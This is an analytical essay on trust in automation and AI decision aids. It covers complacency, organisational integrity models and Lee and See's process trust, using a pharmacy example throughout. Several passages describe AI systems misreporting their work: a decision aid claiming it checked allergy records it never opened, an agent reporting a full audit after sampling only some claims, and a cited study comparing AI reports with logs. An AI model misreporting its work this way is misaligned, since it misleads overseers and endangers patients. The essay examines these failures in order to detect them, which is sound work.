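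Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 paper also quoted by Aerossurance, proposed replacing the word "complacency" with a distinction between how people perceive a risk and how much of it they tolerate. The pharmacist might have a wrong estimate of p, or might be willing to accept the loss, and the remedies differ. Better information about the aid's errors would help correct the estimate, but would do little for a pharmacist who knows the odds and thinks the risk to the patient is acceptable.

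Even a good estimate of a system's reliability goes out of date. Lee and See note that bad weather or poor maintenance can degrade automation until relying on it is no longer appropriate. They also report that trust has inertia and keeps adjusting for some time after a fault, which is a problem even when people see the fault. If the hospital opens a children's ward and the aid handles children's doses badly, the pharmacist can infer little about the new orders from her two good years with adult patients, and she may see nothing that prompts her to reconsider.

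A single value of p also leaves out differences between orders. Suppose the aid misses 10 errors in 10,000 orders, and 8 of the 10 are in a small group of unusual orders, such as those for rare drugs or for patients with failing kidneys.

| Orders | Number | Errors the aid missed | Chance of an error | Checking pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 200 | 8 | 4% | 62.5 minutes |
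| Routine | 9,800 | 2 | about 0.02% | 12,250 minutes |
| All | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 2,500 minutes |

Checking all 10,000 orders would take 333 hours and find 8 of the errors on average, while checking only the unusual ones would take less than 7 hours and find 6.4. A pharmacist who skips almost every order may therefore be monitoring very well, and better than a colleague who checks far more orders at random. It is hard to judge someone's monitoring by how often they check without knowing which orders they chose.

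The unusual orders may also be the hardest to check. If a check on a rare drug takes 10 minutes and finds only half of the errors, the threshold for those orders rises from 62.5 minutes to 500. Some checks can't find the error at all. Rereading the false line about the allergy record, for example, has a d of zero, so the calculation gives the pharmacist no reason to reread it, however severe the allergy. But her signature then doesn't protect against this error, even if the hospital counts it as a safeguard, and the patient needs somebody to make a different check, such as opening the record itself.

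### What a charge of complacency has to show

To call someone complacent, an investigator needs to know what the person checked and what those checks could have found. The investigator also needs a standard for how much checking was enough. This can be a rule the person had to follow, such as a duty to verify every diagnosis, or the amount of checking that is worth the effort, counting the losses to everyone affected. The standard must be based on what the person knew or could reasonably have found out at the time, because a failure looks far more likely after an accident than it did before. The person must also have had the time and means to meet the standard.

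Investigators often use the word "complacency" on much less evidence. When the Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, the most common factor was "complacency and over familiarity", at 75 per cent. Aerossurance raises the possibility that the term was a convenient label.

The officers of the Royal Majesty probably fail the test because they did not compare the GPS position with the Loran-C receiver, not because they checked too seldom. Their hourly plotting could not have revealed the fault, but that comparison could have. It became more useful as the ship neared land, where an error of several miles could run it aground. The company and the installer share the blame, but neither prevented an officer from reading the Loran-C receiver.

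Whether the pharmacist should have checked depends on the order. Skipping the check on the methotrexate is hard to defend, even if the aid almost never misses a daily dose entered in place of a weekly one, because the drug is dangerous and the error is quick to spot. She should also have looked at the newer blood test before deciding on the antibiotic, since it was two clicks away and a wrong decision could harm the patient whether she cut the dose or left it alone. With the amoxicillin, the screen showed that the aid had checked the record, so approving the order was not complacent unless she had some reason to doubt this.

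## What did Mayer, Davis and Schoorman mean by integrity, and can a machine have it?

Suppose the pharmacist had asked a colleague, instead of a computer, to check the amoxicillin patient's allergy record, and he told her it was clear. If she had not seen him open it, she would go by what she knew of him, including whether he was the sort of person who reports a check he has not made. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) call the quality she would be relying on integrity. Their paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, gave management researchers a vocabulary for such judgements, and people who write about AI agents have since borrowed the term "integrity" from it.

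### Trust when nobody is watching

The 1995 model concerns two specific parties in an organisation, such as an employee and a manager. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the other, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from both cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any double-dealing. The manager has removed the risk, so the employee doesn't need to trust the colleague. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but this makes employees unwilling to bring him bad news.

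This willingness depends partly on the trusting person's general propensity to trust, which varies between people and matters most before they know anything about the other party. The rest depends on how they see the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, which together make up perceived trustworthiness. Ability is specific to a domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to this particular person, apart from any profit motive, as a mentor does for a protégé. The three can vary independently. For example, a protégé may keep quiet about a mistake because a very able mentor with well-known integrity may still put the company first.

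People then compare their trust with the perceived risk, meaning the chances of gain and loss apart from their beliefs about the other party. If their trust is greater, they act on it, which Mayer and colleagues call "risk taking in the relationship". The pharmacist might let a junior colleague handle an antihistamine order alone but not a methotrexate order, although she trusts him equally with both, because a mistake with methotrexate can kill. The outcome changes how she sees his ability, benevolence or integrity the next time.

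Mayer and colleagues gave monitoring as an example of not taking the risk. By that measure, the pharmacist took more risk in relying on the aid as her checking declined over two years. The model can help explain why she did so, but it can't be used to judge whether she should have.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, tried to reconcile this definition with Lee and See's, in which trust is an attitude. They treat Lee and See's attitude as perceived trustworthiness. A person weighs it against perceived risk, and the result is trust, which they define as an intention. This is useful, but it changes the 1995 model slightly. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people weigh trust itself against the risk, and the result is an action.

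### Principles the other person accepts

Mayer and colleagues define integrity as the trusting person's perception that the other party "adheres to a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable" (the trustor is the person who trusts). They name four things that affect this perception:

- how consistent the party's past actions have been
- what credible people report about the party
- whether the party seems to have a strong sense of justice
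- how well the party's actions match its words

The principles have to be acceptable because someone can stick faithfully to bad ones. Mayer and colleagues took this point from the philosopher Lynne McFall. A businessman committed only to profit at any cost may follow his principles consistently, but an employee who rejects them won't think he has integrity. Two people can therefore disagree about someone's integrity even when they have seen all the same conduct. If the pharmacist believes that someone must open the allergy record for every order, and her manager thinks that once a year is enough, they will disagree about the integrity of a colleague who opens it once a year.

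Consistency alone is not integrity either. People wonder what someone values when his behaviour keeps changing, but a person can also be consistently selfish. This matters for software, which can be extremely consistent. The pharmacist's aid, for example, has shown the same line about the allergy record for two years.

The model leaves out whether perceptions of integrity are accurate. Mayer and colleagues wrote that the perceived level of integrity is what matters in evaluating trustworthiness, whatever the reasons behind it. That is sensible for predicting whom people will trust, since a skilled liar may win as much trust as an honest person, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to believe a particular report.

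Their Proposition 3 holds that integrity affects trust most early in a relationship. A newcomer can learn about a manager's integrity from other people and by watching how the manager treats them. Learning whether the manager cares about the newcomer in particular takes direct dealings, so the effect of benevolence grows later. The proposition compares integrity with benevolence, not with ability, so a new pharmacist could still care most about whether her colleague can read a chart.

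Mayer and colleagues' theory is about people, and they did not extend the proposition to software. If the proposition also held for software, the pharmacist would stay in the early stage, when integrity counts most, for as long as she had no evidence that the aid cared about her.

### A plastics factory and 132 samples

Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tested the model over 14 months at a small plastics manufacturer in the American Midwest. Employees complained that the company's appraisals did not reflect their work and that good work did not lead to better pay. Mayer and Davis wrote that managers had to "walk the talk"; if a company claims to reward performance but has a bad appraisal system, management's actions don't match its words.

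The company brought in a new appraisal system, in which employees rated themselves and then had to reconcile their ratings with their supervisor's. The company appraised people on the anniversary of their hiring, so who went through the new system first was more or less a matter of chance. Of the 79 people who gave usable answers both before the change and nine months later, 22 had experienced the new system and 57 had not. (One of the paper's tables reverses these numbers.) Trust in top management rose by .36 on a five-point scale among the 22 and by .03 among the 57.

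Ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity also rose more among the 22 who had experienced the new system, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Integrity went from 3.33 to 3.60 in this group and from 3.07 to 3.12 among the others. Mayer and Davis suggested that people combine the three factors in their own ways, so trust can rise clearly even if no single factor does. But if people can weigh the factors in any way, hardly any result could count against the model. It seems at least as likely that 22 people were too few for the differences to reach significance. The researchers also couldn't check whether the 22 had received bigger raises, which might have increased their trust for a different reason.

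Mayer and Davis then analysed 185 people's answers to the last survey. With the other two factors held constant, a one-point difference in perceived integrity went with a difference of .30 in trust, compared with .23 for benevolence and .15 for ability. This was a single survey, and people's answers to its four trust questions were only moderately consistent with one another. On one question, wishing for "a good way to keep an eye on" top management counted as a sign of low trust. On such a scale, a pharmacist who asks for a way to verify her aid's work would score as less trusting, even if she thinks well of the aid.

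Colquitt, Scott and LePine's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007) pooled 132 samples from 119 articles and found that integrity made a smaller separate contribution to trust than ability or benevolence did. The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper, with the correlations corrected for unreliable measurement. The weight shows how strongly a factor goes with trust when the other three stay the same. The last column, derived from the published correlations, shows how much less of the variation in trust a prediction would explain without that factor.

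| Factor | Correlation with trust | Separate weight | Lost if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | .67 | .39 | about 8 percentage points |
| Benevolence | .63 | .26 | about 3 points |
| Integrity | .62 | .15 | about 1 point |
| Propensity to trust | .27 | .12 | about 1 point |

Together, the four factors account for about 55 per cent of the differences in trust. About 42 of those 55 points can't be assigned to any one factor, because people who rate someone as able usually also rate them as benevolent and honest (the three factors of trustworthiness correlate at .62 to .68). So the single point assigned to integrity alone doesn't show that people ignore it. Colquitt and colleagues warned that questionnaire respondents may find it hard to distinguish the three factors.

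Integrity had the largest weight in the factory and the smallest of the three in the pooled studies. This may be partly because the factory workers were rating their top managers. Colquitt and colleagues found that integrity correlated with trust at .58 in 30 samples about leaders but only .11 in 4 samples about coworkers, though results varied widely across those 4. They suggested that fairness and kept promises matter more when the other party has power. A decision aid has no power of that kind over a pharmacist, but her hospital does, and the company that sells the aid has some over the hospital. If the finding applies to her case at all, it probably applies better to these organisations than to the software.

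Colquitt and colleagues also counted ratings of procedural justice as ratings of integrity. Procedural justice here means that someone makes decisions consistently, ethically and without bias. Some of what researchers have measured as integrity is therefore people's opinions of how someone makes decisions, which is close to the link Lee and See made between integrity and process.

In many of the pooled studies, the same people answered questions about trust and trustworthiness at the same time, so those studies can't show which causes which. Neither paper tests Proposition 3, because the factory's employees had worked there for 3.7 years on average, and Colquitt and colleagues did not compare new relationships with old ones.

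When Schoorman, Mayer and Davis revisited their model in 2007, they reported that ratings of benevolence and integrity tended to correlate in laboratory studies, where people have only just met, and to be more distinct in field studies of longer relationships. They concluded that people judge ability and integrity quickly and benevolence slowly. This fits the reasoning behind Proposition 3, but how early people form a judgement is a separate matter from how much it affects their trust.

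They also extended the model to trust between groups and between organisations, and said more about controls. If the risk is greater than the trust, a control such as an audit can lower the risk enough for someone to go ahead. But very strong controls can stop trust from developing, because people credit the controls for the other party's good behaviour. An independent record of which charts the aid opened could therefore let the pharmacist rely on the aid without thinking any better of it, which may be all the hospital needs.

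### Is the aid more like a colleague or the weather?

The 1995 definition of trust applies to an identifiable party "who is perceived to act and react with volition". Mayer and colleagues gave the example of a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain. He takes a risk on the weather, and a good forecast would change how he sees that risk. But he doesn't trust the weather, because it isn't a party he could make himself vulnerable to.

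Lee and See treat automation as having no intentions of its own, and in this respect it is like the weather. But people design automation for a purpose, so unlike the weather, it carries its designers' intentions. Lee and See also noted that people may attribute intentions to automation as it becomes more sophisticated.

Two other remarks in the 1995 paper count against machine integrity. Employees may doubt a middle manager who suddenly contradicts his earlier decisions, but they stop doubting his integrity when they learn that he was following orders. Where an organisation controls people tightly, others may attribute a good action to the controls rather than to trustworthiness. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows that a conventional program does only what its programmers wrote should not judge its integrity by whether its reports are true.

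However, the definition requires only that someone perceive volition. Mayer and Davis accepted that a large company may take on "a life of its own" in its employees' eyes, and that employees may trust or distrust it separately from its managers. If the pharmacist thinks of her aid that way, the model can describe her trust in it. That doesn't show that the aid deserves her trust, and people who write about machine integrity give quite different answers about whether it does.

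### Does only the maker have integrity?

Many philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. In 1986 Annette Baier illustrated the difference with a story about Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. In 2020 Mark Ryan argued that people can only rely on AI, because it has no feelings towards them and nobody can hold it responsible. On this view, the trust and the integrity belong to the people behind the machine. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) similarly holds that trust in AI is possible only if those who design, deploy and govern it act with integrity "in both intention and practice".

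This works quite well for the aid that displayed "allergy record checked, no allergy found" without opening the record. Somebody wrote that line and let it appear without confirmation that the check had happened. If the vendor knew about the fault and sold the aid anyway, it lacked integrity. If it had never considered what would happen when the link to the database broke, it lacked ability, and we could judge its integrity by how quickly it warned other hospitals once it found out. The difference matters to the hospital because a vendor that conceals one fault may well be concealing others.

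But an honest vendor can still sell an aid that displays false lines. The Royal Majesty's autopilot misled the officers about where its positions came from, even though its maker had been candid in the manual about the risk of inattention. If the pharmacist knows that a vendor is honest, she has some reason to expect careful work, but she can't infer from that whether the aid opened this patient's record.

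The vendor's integrity is even less of a guide if a language model writes the report, because no programmer chose the sentence on the screen. Although the vendor can answer for how it built and tested the system, it can't vouch for each sentence the way the pharmacist's colleague vouches for what he tells her.

The patient trusts the pharmacist and may not know that the aid exists. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) has people rate the integrity of human experts who work with AI, meaning whether the experts follow appropriate principles or professional standards. The pharmacist also makes a statement when she signs. If her signature means that she has checked the prescription herself, but she relied on the aid's result, then she has not done what she says she has done. If it means only that she has reviewed the aid's results, the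 signature is accurate, though the patient may think it means more.

### People rate the machine anyway

Users often don't make the philosophers' distinction. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire on trust in robots that separates trust in performance, such as whether a robot is reliable and capable, from moral trust, such as whether it is sincere, is ethical and "has integrity". People can answer that an item does not fit the robot, which lets researchers distinguish those who think a robot has little integrity from those who think the question makes no sense. Without that option, both groups might choose a low number or the middle of the scale.

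Recent studies have asked users of AI systems similar questions. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) asks people how far they agree that an assistant that analyses Reddit posts "is honest" and that they consider it "to have integrity". The study also includes an AI quiz that asks who is primarily responsible for an AI system's ethical considerations, with human developers and the AI system itself among the possible answers. Someone could choose the developers and still rate the assistant as honest, much as people call a set of scales honest without holding it responsible for anything.

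High integrity ratings may reflect trust in the setting where a machine is used rather than in the machine itself. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), ratings of benevolence and integrity formed a single factor, separate from competence. The study interprets that factor as a form of institutional trust, a sense that using this kind of technology in a given setting is normal and that safeguards surround it. A pharmacist who agrees that her decision aid has integrity may mean that she trusts her hospital not to buy a bad one. Another possibility is that benevolence and integrity merged because people had too little evidence of benevolence to judge it separately, which is the reason Schoorman and his co-authors gave in the case of strangers.

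For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. Their overall trust depended most on how expert they thought ChatGPT was and how they judged its ethical risks, while its human-likeness and reputation had no significant effect. Ethical risk was the survey's closest measure to integrity, but the two differ, because a student can worry about privacy or cheating without having an opinion on whether ChatGPT keeps to acceptable principles. Students who reported understanding how language models work trusted ChatGPT somewhat less than those who did not or were unsure (3.06 compared with 3.35 on a five-point scale).

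If the pharmacist judged the aid by the four things that Mayer and colleagues listed, it would do well, but the ratings would not help with the allergy record. The aid has been perfectly consistent. Her colleagues speak well of it, though they have only seen the same screens. She would probably leave out a sense of justice, which is hard to look for in a screening program. What the aid reports seems to match what it does, but she has only seen the reports. She would give it the same high rating whether the database link was working or broken.

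### Comparing words with deeds

Other people could measure the mismatch that she can't see. In 2002 the management scholar Tony Simons proposed the term "behavioural integrity" for the perceived match between a manager's words and deeds, whether or not the manager's principles are good. For a machine, people can check the match directly instead of relying on perception. If the hospital's database keeps its own log of which records the aid opens, someone can compare the log with what the aid displayed, without having to decide whether the aid has a will or whether a false line on a screen is a lie.

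Suppose the aid displays "allergy record checked" for 1,000 patients who are about to receive amoxicillin, but the log shows that it opened only 990 of their records. The hospital can then identify the 10 records the aid didn't open and check them.

The comparison with the log finds failures that the hospital would miss if it simply watched for harm. If one patient in ten has a penicillin allergy, only one of those 10 missing checks would be expected to matter, so the comparison finds ten times as many failures, and finds them before anyone takes the drug. This is a reason to use the comparison even if the actual trustworthiness of an AI system is defined, as Wisniewski and colleagues define it, by the gains and losses likely to follow from using it.

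Students who use ChatGPT can make a similar comparison on a small scale when it gives them references. One postgraduate told Bouyzourn and Birch that he had come to trust it for gathering information, but then looked up some of its references and found that they didn't exist. After that he trusted it less for more complex tasks, but still used it for things like grammar. Among the students as a group, confidence in ChatGPT's references was the strongest correlate of overall trust. Such references are known to be unreliable, so people evidently don't always make the comparison when they can.

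Redefining integrity in this way also removes the condition that the principles be acceptable. An aid that displayed "allergy record not checked" for every patient, and never opened a record, would match its words to its deeds perfectly. To rule it out, the hospital has to list the checks the aid must make, then compare the log with that list as well as with the screen. The list replaces the acceptable principles of the 1995 definition, and people can disagree about what belongs on it, just as they can about which principles are acceptable. The pharmacist and her manager would disagree if he wrote the list and left out the allergy record for returning patients.

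A log can show that the aid opened the record, but not that it compared the allergies listed there with the prescription. Testers could get better evidence of that by adding an allergy to the prescribed drug to a dummy patient's record and seeing whether a warning appears.

Integrity helps people predict what someone will do in a new situation, and this is the hardest part of the idea to apply to machines. Colquitt and colleagues described a sense of someone's moral character as a source of long-term predictability. If the pharmacist catches her colleague inventing an allergy check, she will also doubt what he tells her about kidney tests, because she thinks both reports reflect his character. If a conventional program produces a false line about allergies, she has reason to doubt its line about kidneys only if the same fault could affect both. With a system that writes its own reports, people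 would have to test whether one false line is a reason to doubt the others.

Mayer and colleagues thought that judgements of ability might not generalise from one task to a very different one. A hospital would do better to assume the same about judgements of an aid's truthfulness, and test its reports on allergies, kidney function and drug interactions separately, until someone has shown that truthful reporting in that system carries over from one task to another.

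## What did Lee and See mean by process trust, and did they rank it first?

Lee and See's 2004 review gave three bases for trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. Process means how an automated system operates, and they matched it with integrity in research on trust between people. Some recent writing on AI also credits them with claiming that process matters most to professionals. Professionals may have good reasons to care about process, but finding out whether the review supports that claim requires reading it closely, including how it uses the word "process".

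### What a system does, how it works and why it exists

Performance covers what the automation does now and has done before, including how reliable it has been. The pharmacist has two years of this information about her aid. Purpose covers why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it as intended. If the vendor built the aid for adult patients, she has a reason to distrust it on a children's ward, however many adult doses it has got right.

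Lee and See define process as the degree to which the automation's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. They add that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and if these seem capable of doing what the operators need at that moment. An aid's algorithms can be suitable or well understood without being both. When a patient's kidneys are failing, the pharmacist may distrust a rule because she understands that it limits the dose by age alone. A rule that weighs twenty measurements might suit the patient better, but the pharmacist could not follow it.

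People can learn about process without an explanation. In a 1988 study of workplaces that were introducing computers, Shoshana Zuboff quoted a boiler operator who used to judge the boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire. After the change, the operator said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". Lee and See use the quotation to show that feelings play a part in trust. But the operator had also lost a way to tell how the boiler was running without relying on the control system's displays.

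The three bases come from research on couples. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna argued in 1985 that trust between partners develops from predictability to dependability and then to faith. Muir proposed in 1987 that trust in machines develops through similar stages. Lee and Moray made similar distinctions in 1992 and named them performance, process and purpose.

A 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray contradicted the order of the stages. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose. Faith came first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee and See concluded that the three are kinds of information rather than stages, so trust depends on the information people have. On her first day with the aid, the pharmacist may have only the vendor's description. After a year she has a record of its performance but may still know almost nothing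 about how it works.

### Process and integrity are a loose match

The 2004 review maps the three bases onto the three factors in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model like this:

| Basis of trust | What it concerns | Factor in the 1995 model | Example from the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the automation does | Ability | The aid has caught nearly every bad dose |
| Process | How it operates | Integrity | Its dose rule takes kidney function into account |
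| Purpose | Why its designers built it | Benevolence | The vendor built it to protect patients |

Process and integrity are linked because both concern the character of the trusted party rather than its individual actions. If a colleague opens the allergy record for every patient, the colleague seems to be following a principle, so a pharmacist can expect the same next time. The pharmacist can also expect this of an aid that opens the record for every patient, because it seems to be following an algorithm.

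Process matches integrity only loosely, because an algorithm can be consistent and still be wrong for the job. An aid that applied an adult dose formula to every child would always follow its rule, but its process would be poor in Lee and See's sense. Integrity also requires that the trusting person find the principles acceptable, which is a matter of values. Whether a formula suits children is a medical question that a pharmacist's opinion doesn't settle.

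Lee and See also sorted the characteristics that 14 earlier works had named as grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. They found performance and purpose in 13 works each, and process in only 9. The sorting involved some judgement. For example, they put predictability under process when classifying a 1967 book on managers, although their own definition lists it under performance. Another reader might get slightly different counts, but would have to reclassify a lot to make process the most common of the three.

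Findings about trust in people may not carry over to machines. In a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller and others to what they thought was another person, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both groups when the controller did badly. But trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over the pump when people knew they were dealing with a machine. Those who thought they were dealing with a person also considered how trustworthy they themselves appeared.

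Some later authors use "process trust" to mean the belief that a system followed a required procedure. The pharmacist's aid could carry out every check on the hospital's list and still use a bad dose formula. It would then deserve trust in this procedural sense but not in Lee and Moray's original sense. With the amoxicillin order, the aid may have had an excellent method for comparing allergies with prescriptions, but it never opened the record. "How the automation operates" is broad enough to include that missing step, but the definition in the 2004 review concerns whether the algorithms are suitable and doesn't mention following a procedure set by someone else.

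### Guessing the process from the results

Operators can rarely watch an algorithm at work, so Lee and See say that trust in process relies on inferences from performance. When a system gives good results, people conclude that it works sensibly. People can also reason from how a system works to how well it will perform, or from what the designers wanted to how the system probably works.

The pharmacist can go wrong if she infers the aid's process from its good results. If the aid leaves 10 in every 1,000 allergy records unopened, as in the comparison with the hospital's log, only about one of those 10 patients will be allergic. At 20 such orders a day, she will meet a wrong answer about once every 50 working days, and she may not recognise it. After seeing so many correct answers in between, she can easily come to believe that the aid opens every record.

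Reasoning from process to performance can be much more useful. In the antibiotic case, the aid relied on a week-old blood test. If the pharmacist knows that the aid doesn't pick up new test results until the following day, she can predict that it will go wrong whenever a patient's kidneys recover quickly, even if she has never seen this happen. She could not have learned this from two years of good results.

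### The pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray studied the three bases of trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant, with automatic controllers that participants could use or override. Such simulations keep the essential features of a real plant but let experimenters decide when something goes wrong. Participants rated their trust on a separate scale for each basis, and the experimenters tracked how the ratings changed with faults and with the plant's performance.

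As Lee and See report the 1992 results, changes in how well the plant ran explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two. The process rating was the one that responded most to whether a fault was present. (Their sentence compares process with "the process or purpose dimensions", where they presumably meant performance or purpose.)

This is what one would expect if people can distinguish the three bases. An operator who compensates for a faulty pump may keep output high while knowing that something is wrong with how the plant works. The result doesn't show that process matters more than performance, since a rating can change sharply in response to faults and still have little influence on whether people use the automation. Operators also had some way of noticing these faults, unlike the pharmacist's broken database link.

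A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This is sensible as long as the controllers really are independent.

Lee and Moray found that trust changes gradually. A fault has its largest effect immediately, and the rest of the effect spreads over time. They described this with a first-order differential equation, in which the speed of change depends on how far trust still has to move. A simple equation of this type is dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ, where T is trust, T* is the level it is moving towards, and τ is a time constant that is larger when trust adjusts more slowly.

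Suppose trust and capability are both measured from 0 to 100, and each day the pharmacist's trust moves 30 per cent of the way towards the aid's capability. Both start at 90, then a visible fault cuts the aid's capability to 60. Her trust is 81 after one day and about 75 after two, so she still trusts the aid too much. If the vendor then repairs it, capability returns to 90 at once, but three days later her trust has only reached about 85. The same inertia now makes her trust the aid too little.

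The time-series equation in Lee and Moray's 1994 study accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. That is a good fit, though it may partly reflect people's tendency to keep doing what they were just doing. The figure refers to reliance, not to trust alone. Self-confidence also mattered, as operators were more inclined to control the plant by hand when they had high confidence in themselves and low trust in the automation.

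Trust did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable again. Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who take over a pump by hand no longer see how the automatic controller would have performed. The pharmacist can still compare her aid's verdicts with her own, because the aid displays one for every order whether or not she relies on it.

The review's best evidence that understanding matters comes from persistent faults, which reduced trust until operators understood them and learned to work around them. In other experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people were willing to rely on faulty automation if they already knew about the fault. The pharmacist can correct for an aid that always reads 10 per cent too high, but not for one that varies unpredictably between 3 per cent too high and 3 per cent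 too low.

### Right on average and wrong about the hard cases

Understanding how a system works can also help people to trust it by different amounts in different situations. Suppose an aid is right in 95 per cent of routine cases, which make up 80 per cent of the work, and in 70 per cent of unusual cases. Overall, it is right in 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent. If we treat a person's trust as the success rate they expect (a simplification, since trust is an attitude), several people could look at the same aid and trust it like this:

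| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid's actual success rate | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Uniform trust | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Trust that partly reflects the difference | 93% | 78% | 90% |
| Trust that is 10 points too low throughout | 85% | 60% | 80% |

Uniform trust of 90 per cent is well calibrated on average, but it has poor resolution because it doesn't change when the aid's capability falls by 25 points. The last person has excellent resolution, since their trust falls by the full 25 points, but poor calibration because they underestimate the aid everywhere.

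In 1,000 cases, this aid makes 40 errors in routine work and 60 in unusual work. Someone who trusts it equally on both kinds of work expects 80 errors in the routine cases and 20 in the unusual ones. They therefore have no reason to check the unusual cases more closely, although most of the errors are there. A survey that asked only about their overall level of trust would not reveal the problem.

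Lee and See also describe a related quality, specificity. A person's trust has high functional specificity if they judge each part of the system separately, such as the allergy check and the dose check. It has high temporal specificity if it keeps up with moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do. Trust with a long time constant, as in the example of the repaired aid, has low temporal specificity.

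Lee and See cite two studies in which people learned to trust more appropriately. In Masalonis (2000), training improved people's trust in air traffic control decision aids that were more reliable in some situations than in others. In the other study, pilots who knew that a display's predictions of aircraft movements were not completely reliable divided their attention better between the predictions and the raw data. As the review describes them, neither result required people to understand an algorithm. Information about when and how often the system failed may have been enough.

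So people can sometimes get good resolution from performance information alone, if someone breaks it down by type of case. A hospital could give its pharmacists the table above, for example. But the table won't have a success rate for a drug that came on the market last week, so the pharmacist has to ask how the aid sets its limits and whether that method makes sense for the new drug.

### An attribution that does not hold up

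In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) examines whether AI systems follow instructions about how to do their work. Shin writes in an appendix that Lee and See identified process trust as the most critical dimension for professional domains, and describes it as "confidence that the system followed the right procedure". In the main text, Shin says more briefly that they elevated process trust for professional automation.

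In the accepted manuscript of their 2004 *Human Factors* review, Lee and See present performance, process and purpose as three types of information that all help people reach an appropriate level of trust. They advise designers to show the automation's past performance, reveal its process through intermediate results that operators can follow, and explain its purpose. They give process some extra attention by also advising designers to simplify the algorithms, but they don't rank it above the other two or say that professionals need it more than other people do.

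Lee and See come closest to a ranking in their review when they describe loyalty, benevolence and shared values, which are aspects of purpose, as "the most fundamental and central elements of trust between people". But they are explaining why research on people is hard to apply to automation, which has no intentions. It would therefore be just as wrong to say they rank purpose first for machines as to say they rank process first.

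Lee and See do compare the bases by how durable the resulting trust is. Trust can be quite robust when it rests on several bases and fragile when it rests on only one. Trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. Motives belong to purpose, so this doesn't favour process either. Both findings come from research on people. Robust trust is also not always good. If an aid develops a permanent fault, a pharmacist whose trust is fragile may be quicker to stop relying on it.

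One comparison in the review does favour process. In a 1993 workplace study by Schindler and Thomas, consistency and openness, which both count as process, mattered more for trust in peers than for trust in supervisors or subordinates. But this compares the same qualities across different relationships, so it doesn't show whether people cared more about a peer's consistency than about the peer's competence.

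Lee and See are mostly cautious about procedures in the everyday sense. They report that an organisation that enforces procedures may still fail to win trust if it ignores people's concerns about values. They also describe trust as less important in stable organisations that run on procedures, and more important when a situation calls for adaptation that procedures can't guide. Neither point means that trust depends above all on whether someone followed a procedure.

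The attribution may have come from Shin's description of integrity in the 1995 model as adherence to stated procedures. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wrote instead about principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. If integrity means following procedures, and process is the counterpart of integrity, then process trust looks like confidence that a system followed the procedure. This could explain the change of meaning but not the ranking. Shin's main results don't depend on either, since they come from comparing what AI systems wrote with records of what they did. But the claim that professionals need to know how a result came about has to be justified without relying on the 2004 review.

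### The case for procedure in professional work

The claim can be defended on its own in work where nobody can check the result directly. Suppose an auditor tells an AI agent to open all 50 of a department's expense claims, and two of them are false. If the agent opens only 10, chosen at random, it will miss both false claims 64 per cent of the time and report that it found nothing wrong. If all 50 were genuine, it would give the same report and be right. The auditor can't tell these situations apart from the report. She could open the claims herself, but then she wouldn't need the agent. If she knows that it opened and examined all 50, the report is much more useful to her.

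Diagnosis is similar. A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, which the doctor then narrows down. A doctor who skipped it and diagnosed flu in every feverish patient in January would often be right, and most of those patients would recover anyway. The procedure is meant to catch the few who have meningitis, because it may be too late to help them by the time the outcome shows that the doctor should have considered it.

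Following a procedure is sometimes part of what a professional owes someone, as well as a means to a good outcome. If a hospital must remove patients' names before it sends their records for analysis, an agent that sends the records with the names attached has wrongly disclosed them, even if the analysis is perfect. Similarly, someone who loses a legal case may be entitled to know that the judge read their evidence, even if the evidence would have made no difference.

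Shin makes the case mainly from law and regulation. After Enron collapsed, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required American companies to have internal controls that auditors could examine, in addition to accurate financial statements. American lawyers have a duty of competence, and a lawyer who claims to have reviewed a file can't rely on that claim if the evidence shows otherwise. Shin answers the objection that users care about outcomes and not process by arguing that the law or professional standards require the procedures AI systems most often skip, which gives users a legal reason to care.

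This reply shows that some procedures are compulsory, which is enough for an auditor who could lose her licence, but not that each of them does any good. Shin also lists audit trails among the skipped procedures, although the systems in Shin's own tests kept them 97 per cent of the time.

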